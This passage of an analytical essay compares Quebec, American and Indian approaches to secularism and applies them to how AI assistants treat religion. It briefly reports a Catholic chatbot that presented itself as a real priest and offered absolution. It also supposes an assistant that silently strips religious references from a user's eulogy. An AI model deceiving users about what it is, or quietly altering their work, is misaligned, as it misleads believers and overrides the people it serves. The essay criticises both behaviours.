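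Bill 21 therefore remains in force in December 2026, except for its provision on Assembly members, and so does Bill 9. Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, called Bill 21 legislated discrimination, and Quebec's new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon of the Parti Québécois, demanded a retraction, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec premier criticizes Wab Kinew over reaction to Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The new government has also raised the idea of banning religious symbols for elementary pupils, as France does. The BC Humanist Association opposes both measures from a secular standpoint in *'Canadians rights at risk' with Bill 21 decision*, arguing that a government that decides which symbols are religious in order to ban them is no longer neutral. About 50 families have left one Montreal mosque for other provinces or countries in recent years, and its imam told Gillmore (2026), in *'Shed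 your religion … or you can leave'*, that others might follow.

### An assistant with a religious appearance

A business that builds on a general AI model can give its assistant a religious name, portrait, voice or manner of speaking. The strongest objection to Bill 21 is that it makes a teacher who wears a headscarf choose between her job and a practice she believes God requires. That objection doesn't apply to limits on an assistant's religious features. If a bank replaces its assistant's portrait of a nun with a plain circle, no believer has to make such a choice. The bank may have an interest in choosing its own image, but that interest is much weaker than a person's freedom of conscience.

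The argument for neutral appearance also changes with AI, because a teacher's headscarf is some evidence of what she believes, while a portrait is evidence only of what a designer chose. The same model could be presented as a nun, an imam or a plain circle and give almost identical advice. Users may therefore be mistaken to distrust the nun or to trust the circle. As Maclure and Taylor argue about officials, a plain appearance does not show that there is no bias.

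Open and closed secularism both give a public body, such as a Quebec hospital, reason not to present its AI assistant as a nun. The assistant's portrait is more like the crucifix on the Assembly's wall than the cross around a teacher's neck, because the institution chose to display it. Bouchard and Taylor, who favoured open secularism, wanted the crucifix removed even though they would have let teachers wear crosses. Bill 9 probably forbids such a portrait already, since it bars public bodies from prominently displaying religious symbols in their communications. It exempts symbols that were part of a body's logo or coat of arms on 26 November 2025, which in practice favours Catholic heritage. Because the rule covers symbols, it may not apply to a religious name or a voice that blesses the user.

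Neither open nor closed secularism forbids a private religious assistant that people choose, but such an assistant can still mislead them. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released Father Justin, an animated chatbot in a clerical collar. Users soon reported that it had presented itself as a real priest and offered absolution, which in Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can give. The organisation removed the collar and the title within days. Respect for users' consciences is reason enough to object to this, because a believer could have wrongly believed that a priest had forgiven her sins.

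A business that serves everyone is a harder case. Suppose a health insurer's assistant appears as an imam, and a user sends the conversion request because she is thinking of leaving Islam for another religion. The portrait may discourage her before the assistant replies. Defenders of closed secularism would see the same pressure here that they see in classrooms. Supporters of open secularism would normally weigh that pressure against the freedom of the person wearing the religious symbol, but here no one is wearing it, so even slight pressure is a good reason to remove the portrait. A user who sends the grief request to an assistant dressed as a nun might find the portrait comforting or feel like an outsider, and the insurer cannot know which.

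Letting users choose the assistant's appearance avoids most of this, but the two sides would still disagree about a public school whose tutoring assistant lets pupils pick a portrait. Supporters of open secularism could treat a portrait in a headscarf as the pupil's own expression. Defenders of closed secularism could answer that the school is offering children a religious image, which classmates or parents may pressure them to select.

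Removing every religious sign does not necessarily make a human portrait neutral. A bareheaded woman looks neutral mainly to people whose religion does not ask women to cover their hair. An abstract shape avoids that problem, but an assistant's wording is harder to make neutral. Everyday Arabic includes greetings and phrases that mention God, and many Arabic-speaking Christians use them too. An Arabic assistant that dropped them all would sound odd to many users, while a French one that added their equivalents would sound devout.

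## American separation of church and state

Pennsylvania, the last American state with a ban on teachers wearing religious dress, repealed its law in 2023. American disputes are more about what government says and pays for than about what public employees wear. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from making any law "respecting an establishment of religion" or "prohibiting the free exercise thereof". Lawyers call these the Establishment Clause and the Free Exercise Clause, and the Supreme Court extended both to the states in the 1940s.

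The First Amendment's Establishment and Free Exercise Clauses can conflict. If a state helps a church school rebuild its playground, some taxpayers will object that it is supporting religion, but if it helps every school except the church's, the church will object that the state is penalising its faith.

### Separation and equal treatment

Strict separationists want government not to sponsor or fund religion. Their argument goes back to Virginia in 1785, when James Madison opposed a tax to pay Christian teachers. He argued that nobody should have to pay for a faith, that a government able to favour Christianity could as easily favour one Christian sect, and that official support had made clergy proud and lazy. Baptists in Connecticut, which still had an official Congregational church in 1802, wanted separation to protect their own worship. That year President Thomas Jefferson told them that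 the First Amendment had built "a wall of separation" between church and state.

Some believers still argue this way. In *Oklahoma Families, Teachers and Clergy Urge Federal Court to Uphold State’s Rejection*, the Education Law Center, an American advocacy group, describes a predominantly Jewish group of taxpayers, including clergy, who went to court to oppose a publicly funded Jewish school.

Supporters of equal treatment argue that government funded very little in Madison's time but now pays for most schooling and much welfare, so a rule that it may fund anything except religion puts believers at a disadvantage. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the university paid printing bills for student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that this was viewpoint discrimination, because the university paid for student writing on subjects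 such as racism and eating disorders unless it was written from a Christian perspective. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the university would now be paying for preaching, which Madison had opposed.

Separationists and their opponents both claim to be neutral, but they measure neutrality from different baselines. Separationists compare the government's conduct with doing nothing for religion, while their opponents compare it with what the government does for similar secular activities. An AI assistant that gives long advice about everything except faith is neutral by the first baseline and biased by the second.

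### Four tests for an establishment

In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down two state programmes that helped pay teachers of secular subjects in religious schools, most of them Catholic. It required a law to have a secular purpose, to have a main effect that neither advances nor inhibits religion, and to avoid excessive entanglement between government and religion. Both programmes failed the entanglement requirement because the states would have had to monitor the teachers constantly to make sure they left religion out. Critics objected that the supervision needed to keep a programme secular also made it unlawful.

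Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed asking instead whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing religion. She reasoned that endorsement makes people of other beliefs outsiders in their own political community. The Court applied the idea in *County of Allegheny v. ACLU* (1989), about two holiday displays in Pittsburgh. It ruled against a nativity scene that stood alone on a courthouse staircase but allowed a menorah beside a Christmas tree and a sign about liberty. The endorsement test addressed a real harm to minorities, but it made the legality of a religious display depend on the objects around it.

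In *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a public school in Providence, Rhode Island, had coerced pupils by having a rabbi pray at a graduation ceremony. Pupils did not have to attend or join in, but the Court reasoned that a teenager who stays seated while classmates stand faces their disapproval. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, argued that only legal force or the threat of a penalty counted as coercion.

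The current test comes from *Kennedy v. Bremerton* (2022). A school district in Washington State had put a football coach on leave for praying on the field after games. The Court ruled for him 6 to 3, treating the prayers as private expression, while the dissenters thought players had felt pressure to join in. *Ten Commandments school dispute heading to the Supreme Court* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's statement that the Court had "long ago abandoned" both *Lemon* and the endorsement test. Judges must now interpret the Establishment Clause by "reference to historical practices and understandings". Gorsuch did not explain how closely a modern law must match a historical establishment to be unlawful, and he distinguished *Lee* without overruling it. Lower courts have since disagreed about both points.

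### From permission to fund to a duty to include

Until 2017 the main question about public money was whether a state *could* give it to religious schools. The Court has since held that a state often cannot refuse. Free Speech Center's *Are religious charter schools constitutional?* (2026) traces the change through three cases:

- *Trinity Lutheran v. Comer* (2017): Missouri had denied a church preschool a grant for a safer playground. The Court held that a state violates free exercise when it refuses a generally available benefit to an otherwise qualified body because that body is religious.
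- *Espinoza v. Montana* (2020): the Court applied this reasoning to scholarships backed by tax credits, although Montana's own constitution banned aid to "sectarian" schools.
- *Carson v. Makin* (2022): Maine paid private-school tuition for families in areas without a public school but excluded religious schools. The Court struck down the exclusion.

Under these rulings, a state need not support private schools, but if it does, it cannot exclude schools for being religious. In her dissent in *Carson*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court had reached a place "where separation of church and state becomes a constitutional violation".

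Charter schools test how far the duty goes, because private organisations run them with public money. If a charter school is a public school, the Establishment Clause prevents it from teaching a faith. If it is a private school with a state contract, *Carson* appears to protect it. Oklahoma approved a Catholic charter school, St. Isidore of Seville, and the state's supreme court blocked it in 2024. The US Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in May 2025, which left the state ruling in place without setting a national precedent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had recused herself because of her connection to an early legal adviser to the school, according to Religion Clause's *New Test Case on State-Funded Religious Charter Schools Is Being Assembled*.

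The National Ben Gamla Jewish Charter School Foundation has since applied to open a religious charter school in Oklahoma. The state's charter board rejected the application by 8 votes to 0, and members said the earlier rulings left them no choice (Education Week, 2026). But the board's own lawyers then argued in court for the school. On 24 September 2026 a federal judge, David Russell, issued a preliminary injunction that stops Oklahoma from excluding the foundation. He reasoned that the state's requirement that charter schools be nonsectarian discriminates against otherwise eligible schools solely for their religious character (Raymond, 2026). The order does not finally decide whether religious charter schools are constitutional. At a hearing, Alex Luchenitser, a lawyer for Oklahomans who oppose the school, told the judge that the suit seemed aimed at a return to the Supreme Court. Hiram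 Sasser, a lawyer for the board, said afterwards that appeals would probably continue until that court breaks its tie, according to News From The States.

### Storybooks and the Ten Commandments

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), Muslim and Christian parents sued after public schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to elementary reading lessons and stopped letting parents withdraw their children from those lessons. The Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the parents were entitled to an opt-out while the case continued, because the lessons threatened to undermine the religious beliefs they wanted to pass on. The dissenters argued that being exposed to an idea in class does not burden anyone's religion, and that schools could not function if every parent could veto a lesson.

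In *Stone v. Graham* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky law that put the Ten Commandments in classrooms. States have nonetheless passed similar laws since, and by October 2026 five required or authorised such displays in public schools, according to *Ten Commandments in Classrooms* (Walsh, 2026). The largest of the five is Texas, whose schools have about 5.5 million pupils.

On 21 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, upheld the Texas law by 9 to 8. Religion Clause's *5th Circuit En Banc Upholds Texas Law Requiring Posting of 10 Commandments* (2026) quotes at length from the decision. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote for the majority that *Stone* had relied on *Lemon* and was no longer good law after *Lemon* was abandoned. He said courts should now ask whether a law resembles an establishment of the founding era, and that a poster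 does not, because it does not tell churches what to believe, levy taxes for clergy or punish dissenters. He distinguished *Mahmoud* because teachers had used the Maryland books in lessons.

Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez argued in dissent that lower courts must follow *Stone* until the Supreme Court overrules it. She also thought the posters put more pressure on students than the graduation prayer in *Lee*, since school is compulsory and the text stays on the wall all day. The majority's view on coercion seems right if coercion means forcing someone to worship, but the Supreme Court did not define it so narrowly in *Lee*.

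On 16 March 2026, a federal judge in Arkansas reached the opposite result and permanently blocked a similar state law. Religion Clause's *Court Permanently Enjoins Enforcement of Arkansas Law Requiring 10 Commandments* (2026) reports that the state had agreed that its law requires no teaching about the Commandments. Judge Duncan took such an absence of teaching to show that posters do not indoctrinate, while Judge Ramirez took it to mean that they have no educational function.

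None of these disputes is over. A federal appeals panel heard the Arkansas case in September (Grajeda, 2026, *Appeals court hears arguments over Arkansas’ Ten Commandments in classrooms mandate*). In February, the Fifth Circuit threw out a ruling against Louisiana's law because the challenge was premature (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court showdown over Ten Commandments likely after federal court decision*). Families in Texas asked the Supreme Court to hear their case in August, and the Court will probably not decide whether to hear it before 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year*). Texas's next attorney general, Nathan Johnson, considers the state's law unconstitutional and will not defend it, but the law remains in force (KTRH, 2026, *Future Of Texas Ten Commandments Law In Question After Elections*).

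### Assertive and passive secularism

The political scientist Ahmet Kuru compares the United States with France and Turkey in *Secularism and State Policies toward Religion* (2009). All three had secular legal systems and no official religion, yet they treated religion in schools differently. The United States let pupils wear headscarves, France banned them in state schools, and Turkey at that time banned them in universities as well. Kuru calls the American approach passive secularism, in which the state establishes no religion but allows religion to be visible in public. He calls the French and Turkish approach assertive secularism, in which the state tries to confine religion to private life.

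Kuru explains the difference by what each country's founders had to overthrow. The French monarchy ruled in alliance with the Catholic Church, and the Ottoman sultans also claimed to lead the world's Muslims as caliphs. Republicans in both countries therefore saw the dominant religion as a support of the old regime. The American founders faced no national church allied to a local monarchy. They had many competing denominations, and both sceptics like Jefferson and evangelical dissenters like the Baptists had reasons to oppose an official church. Once an ideology became dominant, it kept shaping policy long after these conditions had passed. A strength of the theory is that it explains why France and Turkey, which differ in religion and wealth, adopted similar restrictions.

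Critics object that Kuru's two types hide variation within each country. In *The Politics of Secularism* (2017), Murat Akan finds three currents competing in both France and Turkey: anticlericalism, liberalism, and a politics that uses state-supported religion to hold society together. The Turkish state that banned headscarves also employed imams and made religious lessons compulsory, so it was not simply pushing religion out of public life. Kuru accepts that rival ideologies compete everywhere and labels each country by its dominant one. But the dominant ideology can change, and Turkish governments lifted most of the headscarf bans in the early 2010s. Kuru counts both American separationists and their opponents as passive secularists, so his typology does little to explain their disputes in American courts.

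Kuru's distinction between assertive and passive secularism describes how a state treats other people's religious expression, not how often the state itself talks about religion. It therefore can't be used to rank AI defaults by how often an assistant mentions religion. An assistant that never raised religion on its own but willingly helped a user write a sermon would be passive by Kuru's definition.

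The distinction between passive and assertive secularism is still useful for judging how an assistant responds when users bring up religion. If a user asks for help with a eulogy and the assistant removes the references to heaven without saying so, it is being assertive, and few people would call that neutral. Separation and equal treatment are better guides to whether an assistant should raise religion unprompted.

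### Koppelman's defence of American neutrality

American law bans official religion but gives religion special treatment, for example by exempting believers from some general rules and paying military chaplains. Andrew Koppelman, a law professor at Northwestern University, tries to reconcile the two in *Defending American Religious Neutrality* (2013). Koppelman argues that American law treats religion as good, but describes that good so vaguely that government takes no side on religious truth. Officials may make room for religion in general but may not declare any doctrine true. Like Madison, Koppelman thinks official support damages the faith that receives it.

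Koppelman accepts the common objection that perfect neutrality is impossible. He claims only that a state can stay out of the particular religious disputes that divide its citizens. The Texas Ten Commandments poster violates this narrower neutrality because the legislature chose one wording of a text that Jews, Catholics and Protestants divide and number differently.

Micah Schwartzman, an American law professor, argues in *What If Religion Is Not Special?* (2012) that religious and secular convictions are alike in the ways that matter morally, so the law has no good reason to single religion out. For example, an atheist pacifist and a Quaker may object to war with equal seriousness, and a definition of "religion" that covers only the Quaker is unfair to the atheist. Extending the definition to every deep conviction would avoid this unfairness, but the ban on establishing religion would then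 also stop government from promoting secular ethical ideals, which few people want.

Koppelman replied that religion is a workable legal stand-in for several goods that no simpler category captures. This is persuasive for judges, who need categories they can apply to millions of people, but less so for an AI assistant, which can ask each user what matters to her.

### The grief and conversion requests

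The First Amendment limits government and those acting for it, so it does not govern how a private assistant such as ChatGPT responds by default. The amendment's reasoning is easiest to apply to a public assistant, such as one that a state health department might run and that receives the grief request.

A strict separationist would want the assistant to give only practical help, as a French town hall's assistant would. One reason is that taxpayers should not fund religious advice. A less familiar reason is concern for religion itself. An assistant that suggested "prayer or meditation" for better sleep would be treating worship as a wellness technique, and a devout Baptist might prefer that it not mention prayer at all.

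Supporters of equal treatment would want the assistant to list religious help beside secular help. If it names local bereavement groups but omits one because a mosque runs it, it repeats Missouri's mistake with the playground. The legal analogy is imperfect because the funding cases concern benefits for outside organisations, whereas the assistant's advice is the department's own speech, and American law gives governments wide freedom to choose what they say. A directory open to any local group is close to the university's printing fund in *Rosenberger*, so under this doctrine a church has a stronger claim to be listed there than a believer has to be told about prayer in the assistant's advice.

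Separationism and equal treatment both rule out an AI steering people towards or away from religion. If it tells a mourner to pray, a separationist would consider that sponsorship of religion, and a supporter of equal treatment would consider it favouritism towards belief. Telling the mourner that prayer is no substitute for real help would be as bad. A list of options can also steer, for example if it describes the parish in three warm paragraphs and the counsellor in one line.

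The courts' tests might be more permissive than either reading. The table shows how each test would probably apply if the department's assistant told every mourner to pray.

| Test | Question | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, effect and entanglement | Is the main effect to advance religion? | Unlawful, even though comforting mourners is a secular purpose |
| Endorsement | Would a reasonable user think the department favours religion? | Unlawful |
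| Coercion | Does the advice pressure the user to worship? | Lawful for an adult who can close the page, doubtful for a pupil at school |
| History and tradition, as the Fifth Circuit applies it | Does it resemble a founding-era establishment? | Lawful, since it taxes nobody for clergy and punishes nobody |

The assistant has to discuss religion when it answers the conversion request, because the user asked about it. If it discusses career changes at length but refuses to discuss this, it treats religion worse than other subjects. A separationist could accept a short reply about her legal rights and where to find help, much like the French one. Equal treatment supports a fuller reply that helps her weigh her reasons, as the assistant would for any major decision, and mentions people in both communities and people who have left them. Neither approach allows the assistant to tell her what to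 choose, even if she wants to leave religion altogether.

The question is harder if a public school provides the assistant and the user is 13. Under Duncan's distinction between a lesson and a poster, an assistant is closer to a lesson because it explains, answers questions and adapts to the child. Under *Mahmoud*, parents could plausibly demand notice and an opt-out even if the assistant never recommended either faith. But the decision protects parents' right to guide their children's religion, so it offers little help to a pupil who asks the assistant because she does not want her parents to know.

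## Indian principled distance

Rajeev Bhargava, an Indian political theorist, calls India's alternative to American secularism principled distance. The state may help a religion, restrict it or keep out of its affairs, and it may treat religions differently, as long as it acts for values such as freedom and equality and not to favour a faith. Bhargava thinks the American approach would offer too little to a woman who objected to a Hindu temple barring women of menstruating age, because the government would have to leave the temple alone and she could only go elsewhere.

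### Three levels of separation

Bhargava (2006) argues in *Political Secularism* that a state can be connected with religion through its ends, its institutions, or its laws and policies. In a theocracy, clergy govern and pursue religious ends. Where the state establishes a church, clergy do not govern, but state and church still share ends. Bhargava concludes that a secular state needs ends of its own as well as separate institutions. Tariq Modood, who defends England's arrangements, disagrees that separate ends are necessary. On Bhargava's account, secular states differ mainly in how their laws and policies deal with religion.

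| Type of state | Ends | Institutions | Law and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theocracy | Shared with religion | Clergy govern | Follow religion |
| Established religion | Shared with religion | Separate | Often favour the official religion |
| One-sided exclusion (French model) | Separate | Separate | The state may control religion, but religion may not influence the state |
| Mutual exclusion (American model) | Separate | Separate | Neither interferes with the other |
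| Principled distance (Indian model) | Separate | Separate | Contact depends on whether it serves freedom and equality |

The French and American rows describe idealised models, as Bhargava acknowledges. In practice, both countries spend public money on religious schools. He thinks the best practice of many Western states is closer to principled distance than their official theories are.

Rajeev Bhargava's main objection to the French and American models of secularism is that they developed in societies where nearly everyone was Christian. In openDemocracy's *States, religious diversity, and the crisis of secularism*, he distinguishes domination within a religion, as when upper castes keep others out of temples, from domination of one religion by another. The French model can weaken the clergy's power over believers, but it does little for a minority in a country whose public life still follows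 the majority's habits. The American model protects denominations from each other but does little for people mistreated within their own religion.

### Unequal treatment for the sake of equality

Bhargava borrows the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treating people as equals. Equal treatment means giving everyone the same thing, while treating people as equals means giving everyone the same concern and respect, which sometimes requires giving them different things. For example, a Sikh may be exempt from a motorcycle helmet law because it would keep him from wearing his turban, a burden other riders do not face.

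The same reasoning can justify more interference with one religion than another. If a government wants to undermine caste, Bhargava argues, it will have to interfere with Hinduism more than with Islam or Christianity. He requires only that the government's motives be non-sectarian and consistent with the values that justify secularism.

The values that guide principled distance include peace between communities, individual liberty, equality, and some autonomy for religious groups. These values often conflict, and Bhargava refuses to rank them in advance. Legislatures and courts have to settle each conflict as it arises, and he regards the resulting vagueness as a virtue in a country as diverse as India.

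The drawback of principled distance is that it often permits opposite policies. In the openDemocracy essay, Bhargava writes that it may let a community keep its own inheritance rules or let the state override them. Someone deciding a particular case has to judge which value matters more there, with little guidance from the theory.

### Untouchability and temple entry

India's constitution of 1950 combines separationist rules with others that a separationist would reject. Article 25 guarantees freedom of conscience and the right to practise and propagate religion. Article 27 forbids taxes earmarked for promoting a particular religion, and Article 28 forbids religious instruction in fully state-funded schools. But Article 25 also allows laws for social reform and for opening public Hindu temples to all Hindus. Article 26 lets religious denominations manage their religious affairs, and Article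 30 lets minorities run schools and bars the state from denying those schools funding because a minority runs them.

Article 17 abolishes untouchability, the practice of shunning the people now called Dalits as polluting, and makes enforcing the practice a crime. In The Hindu's *Development is intrinsic to a secular project*, Bhargava calls this ban the most audacious example of state intervention in religion. Some scholars thought such provisions made India less secular. The American political scientist Donald Smith, whose *India as a Secular State* (1963) was the standard work on the subject, objected to the state's role in reforming Hinduism.

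Bhargava (2006) replies in *The Distinctiveness of Indian Secularism* that Smith judged India by an American standard. He argues that South Asian religions emphasise practice more than belief, so changing people's minds may not change what a temple does. Hinduism also has no church that could order every temple to change, so reform could not come from within alone.

State reform has had limited success. A 1955 law set prison terms for keeping Dalits out of temples or away from sacred wells, but in 1990 a committee in Andhra Pradesh still found 80 temples in 249 villages that explicitly barred them, according to Bhargava in *How has secularism fared in India?*. Dalits could claim their right in court, but it was hard to do so against powerful neighbours.

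### Judges as interpreters of religion

Indian courts have not adopted Bhargava's theory. They mostly use the essential-practices doctrine, under which the constitution protects a practice only if it is essential to the religion. In a 1954 case about a Hindu monastery, the Supreme Court said that a religion's own doctrines should primarily settle what is essential to it. Judges soon began to decide this for themselves. In 1966 a Hindu sect tried to keep Dalits out of its temples by arguing that it was a separate religion. The court ruled that the sect was Hindu and attributed its fears about admitting Dalits to ignorance of Hinduism's true teachings.

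Under principled distance, Bhargava would ask whether a practice denies someone freedom or equality, whereas courts applying the essential religious practices doctrine ask whether the faith could do without it. The doctrine may therefore protect a harmful practice because it is central to the faith, and deny protection to a harmless one because it is optional. In 2022 the Karnataka High Court upheld a ban on headscarves in classrooms partly because it found that Islam does not require them, although some pupils believed that it does. An article in The Hindu has urged the courts to use principled distance instead.

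The triple talaq case of 2017 shows both kinds of reasoning. Some Muslim men in India divorced their wives instantly by saying "talaq", the Arabic word for divorce, three times. The Supreme Court struck down the practice by 3 to 2. Two judges in the majority held that it was arbitrary and so violated equality before the law, which is close to Bhargava's reasoning. The third, Kurian Joseph, held that it was contrary to the Quran and so had never been valid. The dissenters thought that religious freedom protected it and that any change should come from Parliament. In 2019 Parliament made pronouncing triple talaq a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Critics pointed out that a Hindu who abandons his wife faces no equivalent penalty.

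In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 4 to 1 that the Sabarimala temple in Kerala could not keep out women aged between 10 and 50 (Mohanty, *Sabarimala case*, 2026). The temple's tradition holds that its deity, Ayyappa, is celibate. Chief Justice Dipak Misra found that the exclusion was not essential to Hinduism, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud compared it to untouchability. Justice Indu Malhotra, the only woman on the bench, dissented. She argued that courts should not judge whether a faith is rational, and noted that the lawyers who brought the case did not claim to be devotees. Many women who did worship Ayyappa campaigned against the ruling under the slogan "Ready to Wait".

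The court agreed in 2019 to send the wider questions to a larger bench. Nine judges finished hearing arguments on 14 May 2026 (Rajput, 2026, *क्या परंपरा के नाम पर महिलाओं के अधिकार रुकेंगे?*, in Hindi). Their decision will also affect disputes about women's entry to mosques, the rights of Parsi women at fire temples, and excommunication among the Dawoodi Bohras, a Shia Muslim community. On 25 November Justice B. V. Nagarathna suggested that the court would rule before its Christmas break on 18 December (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*). Each judge may write separately, so the ruling may not produce a single test to replace the present one.

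### Towards a uniform civil code

Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis in India have different marriage and inheritance laws. Under Article 44 of the constitution, the state should work towards one civil code for all citizens, but courts cannot enforce this duty. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs India, has long wanted such a code and is now introducing it state by state.

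Uttarakhand's uniform civil code took effect in January 2025. The president has since approved codes for Gujarat and Assam, which ban polygamy, require couples to register marriages and give sons and daughters equal property rights (Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu* (2026)). West Bengal announced a bill in June, and Madhya Pradesh introduced one in July. Amit Shah, the home minister, wants all 21 states that the BJP and its allies govern to have codes by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP’s state-by-state push for UCC raises a key question* (2026).

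Mohan Yadav, chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, defends his state's Uniform Civil Code (UCC) bill as equality before the law and says that Muslim women supported it during public consultations (The Pioneer, *Madhya Pradesh Cabinet approves Uniform Civil Code Bill*, 2026). Opponents in West Bengal accuse the BJP of using the issue to polarise voters (The Week, *Will the UCC Bill trigger the first big face-off*, 2026), and the state's tribal communities fear for their customary laws (Dwivedi, *West Bengal's UCC Push*, 2026).

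Principled distance partly supports these codes, since Bhargava would let the state interfere in religion for gains such as a daughter's equal share of an inheritance. But it also requires the state's motive to be non-sectarian, and many Muslims doubt that it is. Uttarakhand's code also exempts tribal communities, although some tribal customs give daughters no land. If equality justifies overriding Muslim law, the government must explain why it does not justify overriding tribal custom. It can point to the constitution's special protection for tribes, but that is an argument for treating communities differently, and Muslims could make a similar one.

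### Equal respect for all religions

Many Indians understand secularism as *sarva dharma sama bhava*, a phrase associated with Gandhi that roughly means equal regard for all religions. The Supreme Court used the phrase in *Bommai* (1994), where it held that secularism is part of the constitution's basic structure, which Parliament cannot amend away (Scroll.in).

Bhargava sees value in equal respect for all religions, because respecting a religion is compatible with criticising it. But he argues that religious leaders could treat one another with perfect respect while all of them treated women or Dalits as inferior. A state that honoured every religion equally might also ignore citizens who had none. He thinks such a state would look more like one with several established religions than a secular one.

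### Nandy and Madan

Other critics reject secularism altogether. In *Secularism in Its Place* (1987), the sociologist T. N. Madan called it "impossible" as a shared outlook in South Asia, "impracticable" as a basis for state action and "impotent" as a plan for the near future. He reasoned that most South Asians actively follow a religion, and that the division between sacred and secular life comes from Protestant Christianity.

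The social theorist Ashis Nandy separates religion as faith, an everyday way of life that tolerates other people's gods, from religion as ideology, which groups use to compete for power. He argues that the modern state weakens faith and so leaves more room for ideology. Hindus and Muslims lived together for centuries without a theory of secularism, and Nandy would rather build on that habit of tolerance. In Outlook India's *A Billion Gandhis*, he describes his criticism of secularism as a reaffirmation of "proto-Gandhian traditions".

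Bhargava replies that Nandy and Madan attack a Western doctrine that India never adopted. The Indian constitution recognises religious communities and lets the state fund their schools, rather than pushing religion into private life. He also argues that tolerance is not enough, because one can tolerate people and still think them inferior. Dalits, for example, had little reason to miss the old village order. This is a strong answer to Madan but only a partial one to Nandy, who also distrusts the state as a reformer. Principled distance gives the state more power over religion than American separation does, so it depends more on trust in the state.

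### Favouring minorities, or favouring the majority

Hindu nationalists say that Indian secularism has favoured minorities. In the 1950s Parliament reformed Hindu family law, banning polygamy and giving daughters a share of their father's property, but left Muslim law alone. In 1985 the Supreme Court ordered a Muslim man to go on supporting Shah Bano, his 73-year-old former wife. Conservative Muslims protested, and the Congress government passed a law that took divorced Muslim women out of the general rules on maintenance. Several states also manage Hindu temples and their income but do not manage mosques in the same way. The journalist Girilal Jain summarised the complaint as a belief that secularism had deprived Hindus of their rightful place in "their own country" (Jain, in *Secularists & Communalists. Why Both are Wrong*).

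Bhargava replies that a state can interfere more with one religion and still be secular if it has a good reason. That justifies the state's intervention on temple entry, because caste exclusion was most entrenched among Hindus. It does not justify the Shah Bano law, which he criticises for giving in to religious orthodoxy against women's interests. So the nationalists are right about at least one case by Bhargava's own standard, though the law that favoured Muslim leaders harmed Muslim women.

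The opposite charge is that Indian practice now favours Hindus. A Hindu mob destroyed a sixteenth-century mosque at Ayodhya in 1992. In 2019 the Supreme Court called the demolition unlawful but awarded the site for a Hindu temple, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi led its consecration in 2024. A 2019 law gives non-Muslim migrants from Pakistan, Afghanistan and Bangladesh a faster route to citizenship. The government defends the law as help for persecuted minorities, which sounds like principled distance, but the law leaves out the Ahmadis, whom Pakistan punishes for calling themselves Muslims.

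Bhargava has documented much of this record, including the killing of Muslims in Gujarat in 2002, and describes secularism there as "virtually non-existent". He answers that nobody should judge an ideal only by what happens to it where it originated. He adds that the constitution still restrains governments. In 2002, for example, the Election Commission refused to hold an early election in Gujarat while many Muslims were too frightened to vote.

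This defends the ideal but leaves a practical weakness. Anyone can check whether a government has paid for a temple, but it is much harder to check whether its motives are non-sectarian. A government with sectarian motives can therefore abuse a rule that lets it treat religions differently for good reasons, unless courts and commissions are independent enough to stop it.

### The inheritance request

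The user who asks about a daughter's smaller share doesn't specify a faith or a country, so an assistant has to ask or cover the main possibilities. The law varies a good deal even within India.

| Family | Daughter's share if a parent leaves no will |
|---|---|
| Hindu, in most of India | Equal to a son's, including in joint family property since 2005 |
| Syrian Christian, in Kerala | Equal to a son's, since a Supreme Court case brought by Mary Roy in 1983 |
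| Muslim, in Kerala | Half of a son's, unless the parents married under the Special Marriage Act |
| Muslim, in Uttarakhand | Equal to a son's, under the state's civil code |

A Muslim family in Uttarakhand could therefore describe classical doctrine correctly but still be wrong about the daughter's legal share. A Hindu family that cites custom is probably wrong about the law, wherever it lives.

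Equal respect for all religions might allow an assistant to describe the family's doctrine politely without mentioning the daughter's legal rights. Principled distance would not, because Bhargava is concerned with domination within religious groups. The relatives who control the estate have more power than the daughter, and leaving out her rights would strengthen their position.

Bhargava's concern with domination between religions also limits how differently an assistant may treat users of different faiths. If it lectured Muslims about sexism but treated the same question from a Hindu as a routine legal matter, it would reinforce prejudice against a minority. Replies may still differ where the facts do. A reply to a Muslim user would discuss the Quranic verse behind the inheritance rule. A Hindu woman in Rajasthan, where custom often expects sisters to sign their shares over to their brothers,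 might need to know that she can refuse.

The assistant can also describe options that do not require anyone to reject the faith. Islamic law lets parents give property away while they are alive, so a father can equalise his children's shares. In 2023 C. Shukkur, a Muslim lawyer in Kerala, remarried his wife under the Special Marriage Act because they had three daughters and no son, and under Muslim law part of his estate would have gone to his brothers.

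An Indian legislature can decide that the rule is unfair and change the law, as Uttarakhand's has. An assistant can explain the dispute between defenders of the rule and Muslim reformers, and ask whether the traditional justification fits this family. If that justification is a brother's duty to support his sister, the assistant can ask whether he does support her. This question draws on the tradition's own reasoning, and the user can answer it better than any outsider.

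### Reform without a mandate

Bhargava gives the job of reform to a state that answers to its citizens. Voters can dismiss legislators, judges must give reasons, and the constitution binds both legislators and judges. But the state's mandate to reform is weaker over a minority. About one in seven Indians is Muslim, but only 24 of the 543 members elected to the lower house in 2024 were Muslim. A mostly Hindu parliament that rewrites Muslim law is open to a version of the objection Malhotra made to the lawyers in the Sabarimala case, who wanted to change a temple where they did not worship.

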